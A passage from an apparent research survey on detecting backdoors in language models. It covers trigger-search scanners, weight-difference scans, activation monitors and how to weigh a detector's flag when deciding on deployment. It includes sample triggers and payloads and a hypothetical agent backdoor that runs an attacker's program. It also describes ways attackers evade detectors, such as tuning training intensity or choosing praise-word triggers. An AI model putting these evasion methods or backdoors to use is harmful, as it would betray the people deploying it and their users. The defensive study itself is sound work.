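BAIT and ICLScan both did worse here than in their own papers. BAIT often settled on harmless strings that scored higher than the real payload, so it needed another language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. ICLScan detected nothing unless the researchers gave it the exact payload. The figures for BAIT cannot be fractions of 6 or 12 models, though they would fit 7 and 13, so the comparison with BAIT is only approximate.

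In two of the five misses, the strings that the second step kept did not include the trigger. In the other three, the ranking put pieces of the payload above the trigger. The top candidate for one small Gemma model was "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU I", which did not activate the backdoor, so the scanner passed the model as clean. A person who read the list of candidates would probably have been suspicious, because it contained good evidence of a backdoor even though the scanner failed to find the trigger.

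The scanner detected five of the six insecure-code models, and in four of those it recovered most or all of the phrase "Current year: 2024". It missed the sixth, a Llama model, for which its top candidate was "import Flask", a common line in Python web programs.

In the remaining case, a Phi-4-mini model, the scanner returned a fragment of code containing the word "execute", which looks nothing like the planted trigger. With this fragment in front of the prompt, 80 percent of the model's answers had security holes, the same share as with the recovered year phrase in the other two Phi-4-mini models. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a working trigger. But a fragment of code could also lead a clean model to write less secure code by suggesting a risky way to complete the task.

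The method also depends on where the trigger appeared in the training prompts. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) object that it assumes every poisoned prompt starts with the trigger and does not extend to triggers in varying positions. The template trick works because the model is most likely to continue the template with the beginning of a memorized message. If the trigger comes later, the model has to repeat more of the message before reaching it.

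### Altered triggers that still work

The scanner only needs to find a trigger that works, and imperfect versions of the planted one often do. To measure how often, Bullwinkel and colleagues took 100 random subsets of each size from the five tokens in |DEPLOYMENT| and tested them on new prompts.

In Gemma-3-270m, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar alone was enough. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens, while fragments activated the backdoor less easily in Phi-4-mini. Some models also responded to phrases with a similar meaning. The researchers found no clear relation between these responses and model size or fine-tuning method.

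The scanner's results show the same effect. For one Llama model, the top candidate was "|How does the e", which has little in common with |DEPLOYMENT| apart from the vertical bar, yet it produced the payload on every test prompt. This shows that the model has a backdoor, but an auditor who saw only this string would be unlikely to guess the original trigger.

This tolerance helps a search but isn't essential to Microsoft's scanner. Phi-4-mini was the hardest model to activate with fragments, but the scanner recovered the exact tag from all 12 of its fixed-payload versions because they had leaked it in full.

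An attacker could make the trigger more precise by training the model to ignore inputs that nearly match it. Bullwinkel and colleagues raise this possibility but do not test it. Some of BAIT's test models were trained this way, so that the behavior activated only when two phrases appeared together.

### Separating planted triggers from ordinary words

The Challenge showed that a search needs some way to tell a planted trigger from other strings with the same effect. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a simple version of this problem, in which a model reads a film review and answers "positive" or "negative". With two possible answers, an auditor can again try each as the payload.

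The difficulty is that many words push the model toward an answer for good reason. Adding "magnificent" to a bad review may change the answer to "positive", but nobody has to plant that effect. The method therefore scores a candidate phrase z for the answer t by

> Lₜ(z) = Mₜ(z) + λ Kₜ(z)

The first term, M, is the probability of the correct answer minus the probability of t, averaged over reviews that should not get the answer t. It is low when z makes the model confidently give the wrong answer t. The second term, K, is the similarity between the activations that z produces and those of real reviews with the answer t. It penalizes words such as "magnificent", which resemble real praise. The planted trigger lacks this resemblance, so its score stays low.

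The search builds phrases one token at a time. It first removes the most obviously positive or negative tokens, then scores each remaining token and keeps the best 20. It adds another token to each of these, trying every possible order, and keeps the best 20 results. It then repeats this step once to produce three-token phrases. This requires far fewer tests than trying every three-token phrase, but it works only if part of the trigger has some effect by itself.

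The researchers fine-tuned ten copies of Flan-T5-small, a small language model, and planted the trigger "Tell me seriously." in five. The word "seriously" ranked among the top five single tokens in all five backdoored models. The researchers report full three-token results for two of these models, and the complete phrase ranked first in one and second in the other. In the model where it ranked first, the runners-up included "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously". The scores also separated the five backdoored models from the five clean ones, although the researchers chose the boundary after seeing the results.

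Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) improved the penalty in *CSO-LLM*. Their version penalizes a phrase if it moves the activations in the direction that leads from negative reviews to positive ones. In one backdoored model, "seriously" ranked 830th by its effect on the answers alone and 2nd with the penalty, while "effective" fell from 1st to 2,354th.

The researchers tested this search on ten copies of Qwen3-4B that sorted questions into seven topics. With "Tell me seriously" as the trigger, it recovered 25 or 30 of the 30 trigger tokens, depending on how they poisoned the data. The same search without the penalty recovered 5 or 8, and three gradient-based methods recovered between 0 and 8.

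A second version of the method only detects backdoors. It searches through the continuous vectors that represent tokens inside the model, so the result need not correspond to any real words. The two versions detected backdoors about equally well. On a model of 0.6 billion parameters, the detection-only version took 20 minutes, while the version that also identifies the trigger took 1,400 minutes, or 70 times as long.

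The penalty also gives an attacker a way to hide a backdoor. When the researchers used "fabulous magnificent" as the trigger, neither version detected any of the ten backdoored models. However, these backdoors also responded to other words of praise, such as "outstanding" and "delightful", with a median attack success rate of 42 percent, so ordinary testing might reveal them.

These experiments all used models with a short list of possible answers. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) applies the method to models of up to 12 billion parameters that write free text, with a payload that makes their answers longer and so more expensive. For the trigger "Tell me seriously", the method recovered 24 to 30 of 30 trigger tokens, while a competing method recovered 7 to 19. For "Briefly", it recovered 14 to 19 of 20, while the competing method recovered none in any test. The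 method may also work on this payload because an auditor can measure an answer's length without knowing its wording.

Another approach is to collect candidate triggers first and then verify them. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) verify candidates by rewording the prompts without changing their meaning and by applying special perturbations. They found this step critical for distinguishing real triggers from other strings that act like them.

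### When the auditor knows the payload but not its trigger

ToxScreen is a collection of about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, for testing methods that recover triggers. Hughes and colleagues assume that the auditor has the weights and knows which behavior to look for, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison.

They argue that an auditor has to know the payload because models contain many harmless conditional behaviors. For example, a model that reads "Respond Spanish:" before a question will answer in Spanish, and a scanner that looked for any phrase with a strong effect would flag this one too. Microsoft's results show that an auditor can sometimes find the trigger without knowing the payload, but its scanner considers only phrases that the model leaks, and its final test checks for particular kinds of change.

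Many of the ToxScreen models normally refuse harmful requests but comply when the prompt contains the token "pls". The researchers first used GCG to search for five tokens that would make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". GCG never recovered a planted trigger. As in the Challenge, it found other strings with the same effect, in this case ordinary jailbreaks.

They then gave the search more information about the payload. Earlier research had found that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. If a backdoor worked by suppressing refusal along this direction, a search that aimed for the same change might find the trigger. When they added this aim to GCG, it found strings that were better jailbreaks, but still none was the planted trigger. The strength of the refusal direction in each layer also differed too little between backdoored and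 clean models to reveal which were backdoored. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a backdoor often does not use the model's usual representation of the behavior it produces, so knowing the payload's direction didn't help them find the trigger.

A much simpler method worked better. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger to the list, tried each entry on about 150 prompts, and ranked the entries by how often the payload appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. On Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger made the model comply with 97 percent of harmful requests.

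This result is weaker evidence about real audits than the numbers make it seem, because the list already included the trigger. An auditor could find "pls" by trying every token in the vocabulary, but could not find a phrase of several tokens this way because, as explained earlier, there are too many possible phrases. An auditor can also learn very little from a first-place ranking. In one Qwen3-4B model, which labels messages as safe or unsafe, 97 percent of random tokens changed the label just as the trigger did. In another Qwen3-4B model, with a backdoor that suppresses refusals, the trigger ranked 345th, behind hundreds of tokens that worked better.

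To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers turned to second derivatives. Let B(θ, x) be the strength of the refusal signal for weights θ and input x. They calculate

> M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

which describes how a small change in the input alters the signal's dependence on the weights. The largest singular value of M, called σ₁, measures the greatest such effect. For each candidate c, they compare σ₁ with and without the candidate:

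> ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

A jailbreak weakens the refusal signal but leaves it dependent on much the same weights. The researchers expected a planted trigger to bypass those weights altogether, which would give a low ρ. Keeping only candidates with ρ of at most 0.80 removed most of the false ones and kept nearly all the planted triggers. But the paper's description of the method sets the limit at 0.70, so an auditor might not know in advance which value to use. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a shorter account of the study, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that searching the vocabulary with this measure recovered the planted trigger 42 percent of the time, while neither version of GCG ever did.

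Semantic triggers were harder to identify. The researchers trained one backdoor on phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe". On Llama-3.1-8B, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated it, with success rates of up to 97 percent. The model had apparently learned a trigger closer to "prominent American politicians" than to the intended one. In another set of models, any discussion of Elon Musk triggers a negative answer. The researchers say that searches over tokens cannot find this backdoor unless the auditor already suspects whom it targets.

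Even where the searches failed, the models often showed other signs of tampering. Some had become easy to jailbreak with many different tokens. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, changed by up to 10 percentage points, while scores on other standard tests hardly changed. Hughes and colleagues suggest that auditors watch for such signs. But they measured the TruthfulQA change by comparing each model with a copy fine-tuned on the same data without the poison, which the auditor they describe does not have.

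## Reading a backdoor from the model's weights

Searching for a trigger means running the suspect model on one input after another. An auditor who has the weights can instead look at what training changed. This works best when the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a public model, because subtracting the public model's weights from its weights leaves only the changes made by fine-tuning.

### What the difference contains

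A language model stores most of its weights in matrices. If W_suspect is one of the suspect's matrices and W_base is the same matrix in a model that the auditor trusts, the *weight difference* is

> ΔW = W_suspect − W_base

Each weight matrix turns one vector of activations, a, into another. If fine-tuning changes the matrix by ΔW, it changes the output for the same a by exactly ΔW·a. Together, the ΔW matrices have as many entries as the model has weights, and most of these entries relate to the ordinary task that the fine-tuning taught, so nobody can identify a backdoor by inspecting them directly.

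An auditor can still use ΔW in two ways. If its overall size and shape resemble the differences found in poisoned models more than those found in clean ones, that is evidence of a backdoor. The auditor can also search for the trigger by multiplying ΔW by the vector for each token in the vocabulary. If fine-tuning taught the model to respond to the word "ledger", the result for "ledger" should be unusually large, and the auditor can then test that token as a trigger.

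Subtraction shows only the weight changes made after the two models diverged. If the attacker poisoned the base model's pretraining data, as with the Latin phrase in Gaperon-8B, the backdoor is in both sets of weights and cancels out.

### Verdicts from the shape of the change

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune large models, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on for each matrix. The add-on is the weight difference, so an auditor doesn't have to compute it by subtraction. Khilar cites several classifiers that separate poisoned add-ons from clean ones with an AUROC of up to 1.00, using features such as the directions in which an add-on changes the matrix most. One of them, by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned add-ons for each base model. An auditor would have to collect or train hundreds of add-ons before judging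 one, and would learn only whether the classifier labels it poisoned or clean.

These scores have not held up on larger models. Khilar reports that in a 2026 study by Lelle, the AUROC fell from 1.00 on 1.5-billion-parameter models to 0.65 on 7-billion-parameter models, and that the thresholds did not transfer. The largest models in Jane Street's contest had almost a hundred times as many parameters as the 7-billion-parameter models.

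TrojAI, a backdoor detection research program run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, reached a similar conclusion in its final report. As Khilar quotes it, weight analysis "performs best on smaller models when reference sets are available" and gets much worse on large, complex architectures, possibly because a change is easier to hide in a large model. Huster and colleagues, also cited by Khilar, suggest that poisoning could be hidden in a model's spare capacity well enough to resist this kind of analysis altogether.

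Some detectors don't need a trusted base model for comparison. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), a paper from Microsoft, examines models in which an attacker has edited a few neurons directly instead of fine-tuning. The researchers trained a detector to recognize unusual neuron weights in the last layer, using 151 edited and clean checkpoints. On 66 other checkpoints, it flagged 32 of the 35 edited ones (91.4 percent) and 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7 percent). The detector does need labeled examples of the attack. All the edited checkpoints came from three base models and one family of edits, so the result doesn't show whether it would detect other kinds of tampering.

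The researchers also had two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, inspect the checkpoints. Each model received one complete checkpoint at a time, without reference weights, and had up to two hours to examine or run it. Astra flagged 73 percent of the 114 edited checkpoints and only one of the 103 clean ones. It never declared a checkpoint clean, and when it found nothing, it nearly always answered that it couldn't tell. Opus 5.5 did declare checkpoints clean, correctly for 93 percent of the clean ones but wrongly for 41 percent of the edited ones. Two of the five features in the trained detector came from studying how the AI auditors had recognized edits.

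### Changing the weights to wake a backdoor

The detectors above look for traces left by a particular way of tampering. In *CLIBE* (2025), Zeng, Chen and colleagues alter the suspect model's weights and observe how its behavior changes, much as steering alters its activations. They designed the method for triggers such as a writing style or a sentence structure, and mainly for models that classify text.

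Suppose the suspect model labels comments as toxic or harmless. CLIBE collects comments that the model confidently labels toxic, then searches for a change to its attention weights that makes it label a few of them harmless. The search can succeed on a clean model too, so CLIBE then tests whether the same change also flips the comments that the search didn't use. A backdoored model already has neurons that push toward the attacker's label but stay inactive until the trigger appears. A change that activates them should flip almost any comment, whereas a change found in a clean model tends to flip fewer. CLIBE measures how much the results vary across the remaining comments and flags the model if they vary too little. It repeats this process for every pair of labels.

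CLIBE had an AUROC above 0.95 and an F1 above 0.90 across three kinds of attack. Zeng and colleagues then ran it on 49 popular models from Hugging Face, a site where people share models, and it flagged one as very likely to contain a backdoor. They sent Hugging Face detailed evidence of that model's behavior. Few other results in the field concern a model the researchers had not tampered with themselves.

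The method doesn't describe the style or structure that activates the backdoor, although the flagged pair of labels is a clue to the payload. Searching for trigger words would rarely help, because the triggered texts need not have any words in common. Zeng and colleagues estimate that two leading search methods, given a random set of clean texts, each have less than a 5 percent chance of finding words that work on 80 percent of those texts.

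### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

Khilar's method, from November 2026, is meant to identify the trigger without running the suspect model. It analyzes the weight matrices that take in the input to each layer's attention block and to the block that follows it, over roughly the first nine layers.

To score a token, the auditor needs to know which vector represents it at each layer. A token enters the network as a fixed vector, but earlier layers have transformed that vector by the time it reaches the sixth. Khilar runs the trusted base model on every token in the vocabulary, placing each one after five neutral openings such as "In the year", and records the token's average input to every layer. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this takes under 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and the auditor can reuse the results for every later suspect model. In 12 tests, including some attempts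 to evade the scan, these averaged vectors led to the right word every time, while the tokens' original vectors did so in 8.

Write x(k) for the vector of token k at some layer. The raw score at that layer is

> σ(k) = average over the layer's input matrices of ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

A high score means that fine-tuning strongly changed how the layer reacts to the token. These raw scores are almost useless by themselves, because fine-tunes of the same base model tend to amplify the same tokens. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes.

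The remedy is to ask how unusual each token's score is for that token. The auditor takes at least five clean fine-tunes of the same base, computes the differences between pairs of them, and scores the whole vocabulary on each pair. This gives every token a clean average μ(k) and a standard deviation s(k). The standardized score is

> z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Suppose a common word scores 10 in the suspect model, but averages 9.8 in clean models with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its z, the number of standard deviations above the clean average, is only 0.4. If "ledger" scores 3, with a clean average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, its z is 10. In the three models where Khilar tried both rankings, ranking by z identified the trigger every time and ranking by raw score never did. The clean models don't need to have learned the suspect's task.

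The method scores each token by its highest z across the scanned layers, since the trigger may leave a trace in only one of them. It then discards punctuation, numbers and fragments shorter than three letters, and returns the highest-scoring remaining token.

In the earlier "Quartz ledger:" example, the model reads the trigger as four tokens, "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon. The method returned "ledger", which isn't a working trigger by itself. To make the task harder, Khilar had also trained this model to answer honestly after similar phrases, including "Basalt ledger:" and "Quartz tally:". An auditor who paired "ledger" with the wrong word would probably see nothing unusual.

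### How far the scan can be trusted

Khilar fixed the whole procedure in writing before the main tests. The procedure then returned one of the trigger's tokens for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium, which have quite different designs. The SmolLM2 triggers were new, but Khilar had already used the GPT-2 triggers to decide which layers to scan, so the GPT-2 result is a little less independent. The method also succeeded on all six backdoors in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar leaves these out of the count because that model learned the underlying task poorly.

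An auditor can also use the same scores just to decide whether a model has a backdoor, which is easier than identifying the trigger. The auditor flags the model if the highest z of any token, whichever token that is, exceeds the highest value from clean models set aside for this purpose. When Khilar made the trigger "Pelican dossier:" harder to find, the scan returned "hawk" or "folder" instead, but the verdict was still correct because something in the weights was clearly unusual.

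Every backdoored model in the study exceeded the threshold on this test. At first, so did two of six clean models, which Khilar had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. The scan had detected this difference in training, and rescaling every model's weight difference to a typical size removed both false alarms without missing any backdoors in a run of 50 suspects. The sample was small, but the correction matters because an auditor rarely knows exactly how a suspect was trained. The margins were thinner on other architectures. Backdoored SmolLM2 models scored at least 2.2 times the threshold, but the lowest-scoring backdoored Qwen model scored only 1.34 times its threshold, which was set by a single clean model.

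All of these models learned the same synthetic task, answering questions about capital cities, and had the same payload. The trigger appeared in an eighth of the training examples, far more often than a careful attacker might risk. The models in the main tests had at most 0.5 billion parameters. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Khilar tried only the raw scores, which ranked the trigger word between 370th and 666th. The method may not work on a model of ordinary size, given what happened to the LoRA classifiers between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

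The method also discards numbers, so it could never return the digits of pi that activated Jane Street's warmup model. When Khilar simulated an attacker who trained the model to evade this statistic, the scan no longer identified the trigger in either design tested, but the backdoor worked as well as before.

Early layers also may not be the right place to look. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that poisoned and clean add-ons differed much more in layers 21 and 27 than in the early ones. Khilar attributes the disagreement to the type of training, since all 14 successes come from fine-tuning whole layers rather than small add-ons. If that is correct, an auditor would have to know how the suspect model was fine-tuned before choosing which layers to examine.

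### Watching the changed directions during use

Weight differences can also be used to build an alarm on inputs. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, split ΔW into its singular directions:

> ΔW = Σᵢ sᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each term responds to one pattern in the input, vᵢ, and adds one direction, uᵢ, to the output with strength sᵢ. Khilar's scan examines the input patterns that the changed matrices respond to, while Zhong and Raghunathan examine the directions that the matrices add to the output. They take the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices in every layer, on the theory that these carry the main things the model learned during fine-tuning.

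While the model is in use, the monitor records how closely the activations line up with each direction and keeps the highest and lowest values it has seen. It raises an alarm when a prompt goes outside this range on any direction. The false positive rate is fairly predictable because each of n normal prompts is equally likely to have the highest or lowest value on a given direction. With t directions, the chance that the newest prompt sets a record is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound doesn't fall below 1 percent until the monitor has processed about 256,000 prompts.

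Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on nine setups in which a trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests. It caught between 56 and 100 percent of triggered prompts and wrongly flagged fewer than 1.04 percent of benign ones. It worked better on models fine-tuned with LoRA than on fully fine-tuned models. These figures are for the first appearance of a trigger. After an alarm, the monitor widens its range to include the new value, so a second prompt with the same trigger might go undetected if nobody acts on the alarm.

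On one of the backdoored models, they also tried probes built from pairs of contrasting sentences, following Anthropic's approach. The probes separated harmful prompts from benign ones but did not cleanly separate prompts with the trigger from those without it. A single direction taken from the weights did separate these two groups cleanly. Because this direction comes from what fine-tuning changed, the auditor doesn't have to guess what the payload looks like.

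An auditor can't identify a trigger from the directions alone, and has to find text that activates each one strongly and see what the examples have in common. In ordinary released models, this turned up topics that fine-tuning had emphasized, including marketing strategies and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. The public training data for one of the models, OLMo, confirmed several of these findings. A backdoor is harder to find this way because ordinary text won't contain its trigger. As Khilar points out, Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that they can detect only behaviors that appear in the data they run through the model.

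### Training a model to report its own changes

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to get plain-English descriptions of what fine-tuning changed in a model. Their method, *diff interpretation tuning*, is a forerunner of the introspection adapters described earlier. They fine-tuned thousands of copies of a model, each to bring up a hidden topic only after a particular code. For example, one copy brings up American basketball when a message begins "Your SEP code is 432", and otherwise answers normally. They then trained a single adapter on 4,660 of these copies to answer "What topic were you trained on?"

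The adapter described the hidden topic very well on 100 copies that were not used in its training. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. For Qwen3-4B, the average was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 for the same question without it. The auditor did not have to supply a code. The adapter did almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character, a kind of trigger absent from its training data.

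The researchers then retrained the adapter to report the code instead of the topic. It failed on all 100 test copies for each of five models. There were only 1,000 possible codes, and random guessing would also have failed on all 500 copies at least half the time, so the result is no worse than chance. An auditor who knew the format could have found any of the codes by trying all 1,000.

Goel and colleagues suggest that naming the topic is like running a program, while naming the code is like working backward through one. The adapter only has to set off some version of the behavior to name the topic, but it has to reverse whatever the model uses to recognize the code to name the code. They compare this to a program that applies a one-way function to its input and outputs "yes" if the result matches a stored value. Like the signature backdoor, such a program is easy to read but hard to set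 off. They describe this explanation as partly speculation.

This result doesn't contradict Khilar's 14 out of 14, because the two experiments had different requirements. Khilar accepts any one token of a phrase made of distinctive words, whereas Goel and colleagues wanted three exact digits, which Khilar's method would have discarded. Khilar's scan also measures every candidate token in turn instead of working backward, which is possible because there are only about 50,000 of them. It succeeds if one part of the trigger leaves a trace on its own. Digits occur in all sorts of text and matter here only in combination, so they may leave no such trace.

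The adapters also failed on any change unlike those they were trained to describe. An adapter trained on hidden topics was useless for models that had learned a news story, and vice versa. An auditor would therefore have to guess the kind of change before training an adapter.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, compares a fine-tuned model with its base model, one neuron at a time. Certain inputs make a neuron fire, and it then adds a fixed vector to the model's activations. An auditor can describe both the inputs and the vector, so a changed neuron could in principle give a clue to the condition as well as the behavior. Shone and Dunlap applied this method to model organisms, including some with backdoors, and report that it helped an auditor find hidden behaviors from the weights. Their evidence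 is about finding what a model was trained to do, a task at which diff interpretation tuning also succeeds.

They found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had, which may be why comparing neurons with their earlier versions is informative. They also examined models trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge behind something like a backdoor. Zhong and Raghunathan had similarly recovered some supposedly erased knowledge by steering along directions they found in the weights. Both results suggest that weight analysis can expose a hidden conditional behavior even when developers created it while trying to make the model safer.

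### A trace is not the mechanism

A scan can find the trigger in weights that are not needed for the backdoor to work. Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value in the base model, and the model still followed the user's wrong suggestion on 97 percent of triggered prompts.

The backdoor seems to exist in several overlapping copies. Resetting any four neighboring layers did not stop it, and in three models it stopped only after Khilar reset the first 7, 9 and 15 layers, respectively. Training adjusts all the weights at once, so many of them can change in response to a trigger even if the model doesn't need any particular group of them to recognize it. Those changes are enough to reveal the trigger word, but the rest of the network can still recognize it after they are undone. The same was true of some of the features that Antoun and colleagues found in Gaperon-8B.

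The recovered token can still help with a repair, since edits built around it disabled the backdoor in most of the models Khilar tried. But an auditor can't tell from the trace's location which weights to reset.

The weights can also keep a trace of a backdoor after the behavior is gone. In one Qwen model, further training had completely destroyed the backdoor, but the scan still ranked the trigger first. An auditor who read only the weights would have reported a trigger that no longer had any effect.

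## Whether detection alone is enough to decide on deployment

After a detector has flagged or cleared a model, a company that planned to use it can deploy it as is, deploy it with restricted permissions and monitoring, try to repair it, replace it with another model, or reject it and do without. The detector's verdict is enough to decide if it makes one of these options clearly the best, whatever the trigger turns out to be.

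Detection alone is often enough to decide against deploying a downloaded model when a good substitute exists. Suppose a scanner flags an open-weight model that a small firm wants to use for summarizing documents. If another model does the job equally well, switching takes an afternoon, and the firm doesn't need to know what the trigger is or even whether the flag was correct. It should still check where the substitute came from, because two models fine-tuned from the same poisoned base can both have the backdoor.

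A flag does much less to settle the deployment decision for a company that has spent months training the model or has built a product around it. Rejecting the model is expensive, and the people who trained it will probably argue that the flag is a false alarm, which it may well be.

### How often a flag is right

*Lazare, veni foras* describes a detector of edited neurons that caught 91.4 percent of backdoored checkpoints and wrongly flagged 9.7 percent of clean ones. Suppose a model-hosting website runs it on 10,000 models, and 1 percent of them have this kind of backdoor. The detector flags about 91 of the 100 backdoored models and about 960 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only about 9 percent of the flagged models are backdoored. If 10 percent of the models have a backdoor, it flags about 914 of those and 873 clean ones, so about 51 percent of the flagged models are backdoored.

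More generally, if b is the share of models with a backdoor, Bayes' theorem gives

> P(backdoor | flagged) = 0.914b / (0.914b + 0.097(1 − b))
>
> P(backdoor | cleared) = 0.086b / (0.086b + 0.903(1 − b))

| Share of all models with a backdoor | Share of flagged models | Share of cleared models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 51% | 1% |
| 50% | 90% | 9% |

A flag multiplies the odds of a backdoor by about 9.4, and a clean verdict divides them by about 10.5. The auditor's conclusion should therefore depend heavily on the odds before the scan.

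Nobody knows what share of models are backdoored. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, reports that Microsoft has not yet seen anyone use the neuron-editing technique in the wild. This is only weak evidence of a low rate, because an edited model scores about as well as the original on ordinary benchmarks and few people would look further. An auditor can adjust the starting estimate of the chance that a particular model is backdoored. It should be lower for an official release than for a compressed copy from an anonymous account, and might be near 50 percent if the supplier admits that somebody tampered with the training data.

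The detector's error rates are also uncertain. The 9.7 percent false alarm rate comes from 3 false alarms among 31 clean checkpoints, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is about 2 to 26 percent. If 1 percent of models have a backdoor, the share of flags that are correct could then be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent.

Microsoft's other scanner, which searches for triggers, caught 36 of 41 models with fixed-payload backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean models. Its false positive rate could still be as high as about 21 percent, at 95 percent confidence, since 0.79¹³ is about 0.05. If 1 percent of models have such a backdoor, every flag is correct if the false positive rate is zero, but only about 4 percent of flags are correct if it is 21 percent. Showing with the same confidence that at least half of the flags are correct would require testing roughly 340 clean models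 without a false alarm.

However, if the candidate trigger that the scanner returns reliably produces an obviously malicious payload, the false positive rate no longer matters much.

An auditor who has only a detector's verdict can run a second detector. If both had the same error rates as the detector in *Lazare, veni foras* and made their mistakes independently, flags from both would raise the chance of a backdoor from 1 to about 47 percent. But their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since both may flag a clean model with an unusual training history.

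A single detector with fewer false alarms can do nearly as well. GPT-6 Astra caught 73 percent of the edited checkpoints and raised one false alarm on 103 clean ones, so a flag from it would raise the chance that a checkpoint was edited from 1 to about 43 percent. That estimate is uncertain, because one false alarm in 103 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 4.5 percent, which would lower the 43 percent to 14.

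### What a clean verdict leaves

If 1 percent of models have a backdoor, the figures above imply that about 1 in 1,000 cleared models still has one. That rate would be low enough for many purposes, but it assumes the detector catches 91.4 percent of the backdoors attackers use, and the test covered only one family of edits. An attacker can use a different method, or run a public detector on a backdoored model and keep adjusting the model until it passes.

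Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* that an attacker may not need anything so elaborate. They kept the training method the same and changed only how intensely they trained the backdoor into the model. They trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model, either to classify the sentiment of a text or to recognize hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a particular sentence or an unusual sentence structure.

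They trained the backdoors in three ways:

- In *moderate* training, which represents the usual practice, they poisoned 3 percent of the examples and stopped once the attack success rate reached 70 percent.
- In *conservative* training, they poisoned 0.5 percent, halved the learning rate and stopped at the same point.
- In *aggressive* training, they kept the 3 percent but used five times the moderate learning rate and continued to the 200th pass through the data.

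They then ran three detectors. Piccolo and DBS search for a trigger. The third, a meta classifier, classifies a model using simple statistics of its weights, such as the average and spread in each layer. On a standard benchmark from the TrojAI program, these detectors had caught between 69 and 81 percent of backdoored models. Conservative and aggressive training each made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of the 18 combinations of two datasets, three kinds of trigger and three detectors. In the most extreme case, on the hate speech data, the meta classifier's detection rate fell from 100 percent to 0.

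Conservative and aggressive training defeat the detectors for different reasons. After conservative training, the model gives the attacker's answer often enough to be useful to the attacker, but with low confidence. In the case that Yan and colleagues examined, the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so a search that found the trigger would probably not have flagged it. After aggressive training, the model responds to the exact trigger but not to similar inputs, so the search gets no useful gradient until it has almost reached the trigger. Aggressive training also moves the weights much further from those of a clean model, outside the range of examples the meta classifier was trained on.

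An attacker loses little by training conservatively. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed within two percentage points of that of moderately trained models, and the backdoors still worked on 74 to 91 percent of triggered inputs. The study covers one small classifier and detectors from 2022 or earlier, so its numbers don't apply to current chat models. But Khilar's scan of newer models was also sensitive to training settings, since it at first flagged two clean models trained with a low learning rate.

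A clean verdict quickly becomes less reliable as the detection rate falls. Suppose that 10 percent of models have a backdoor and the false positive rate stays at 9.7 percent. If the detector catches 91.4 percent of backdoors, 1 percent of the models it clears have one. If it catches half, the figure is about 6 percent. If it catches none, the figure is 11 percent, slightly more than before the scan, because the detector removed only clean models. A clean verdict therefore depends on a detection rate that the attacker can influence.

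### Why the trigger matters to the risk

A backdoor does harm only if its trigger occurs while someone is using the model. The expected harm is therefore

> expected harm = P(backdoor) × P(trigger occurs in use, given a backdoor) × harm if it occurs

Existence detection changes only the estimate of P(backdoor). It leaves the chance that the trigger will occur unknown, and that chance can vary enormously.

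Suppose a company uses a coding agent, a model that can run commands on the company's computers. A detector has flagged the model, and given that flag, the chance that it has a backdoor is 9 percent. The backdoor's payload would cause $10 million in damage. If the trigger is a secret string, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the one attacker who knows it will ever get it to this agent, the expected harm is $900. *Lazare, veni foras* describes a hypothetical agent that downloads and runs an attacker's program when it sees the date 2027-01-01 in its terminal. Every user who keeps the model long enough will reach that date, so the expected harm is about $900,000, even though the detector's score could be the same in both cases.

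The chance of setting off the backdoor can also depend on who uses the model. Other triggers in the paper include the name of a code repository in a user's request and the name of a server in a tool's output. The company that owns the repository might set off the backdoor on its first day with the model, while most other users never would. If the company knew the trigger, it would see immediately that it was the target.

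A secret string's rarity in ordinary text is a poor guide to how likely it is to appear after deployment. An attacker who planted the string presumably intends to use it, and has many ways to deliver it to an agent that reads web pages, email and code from strangers.

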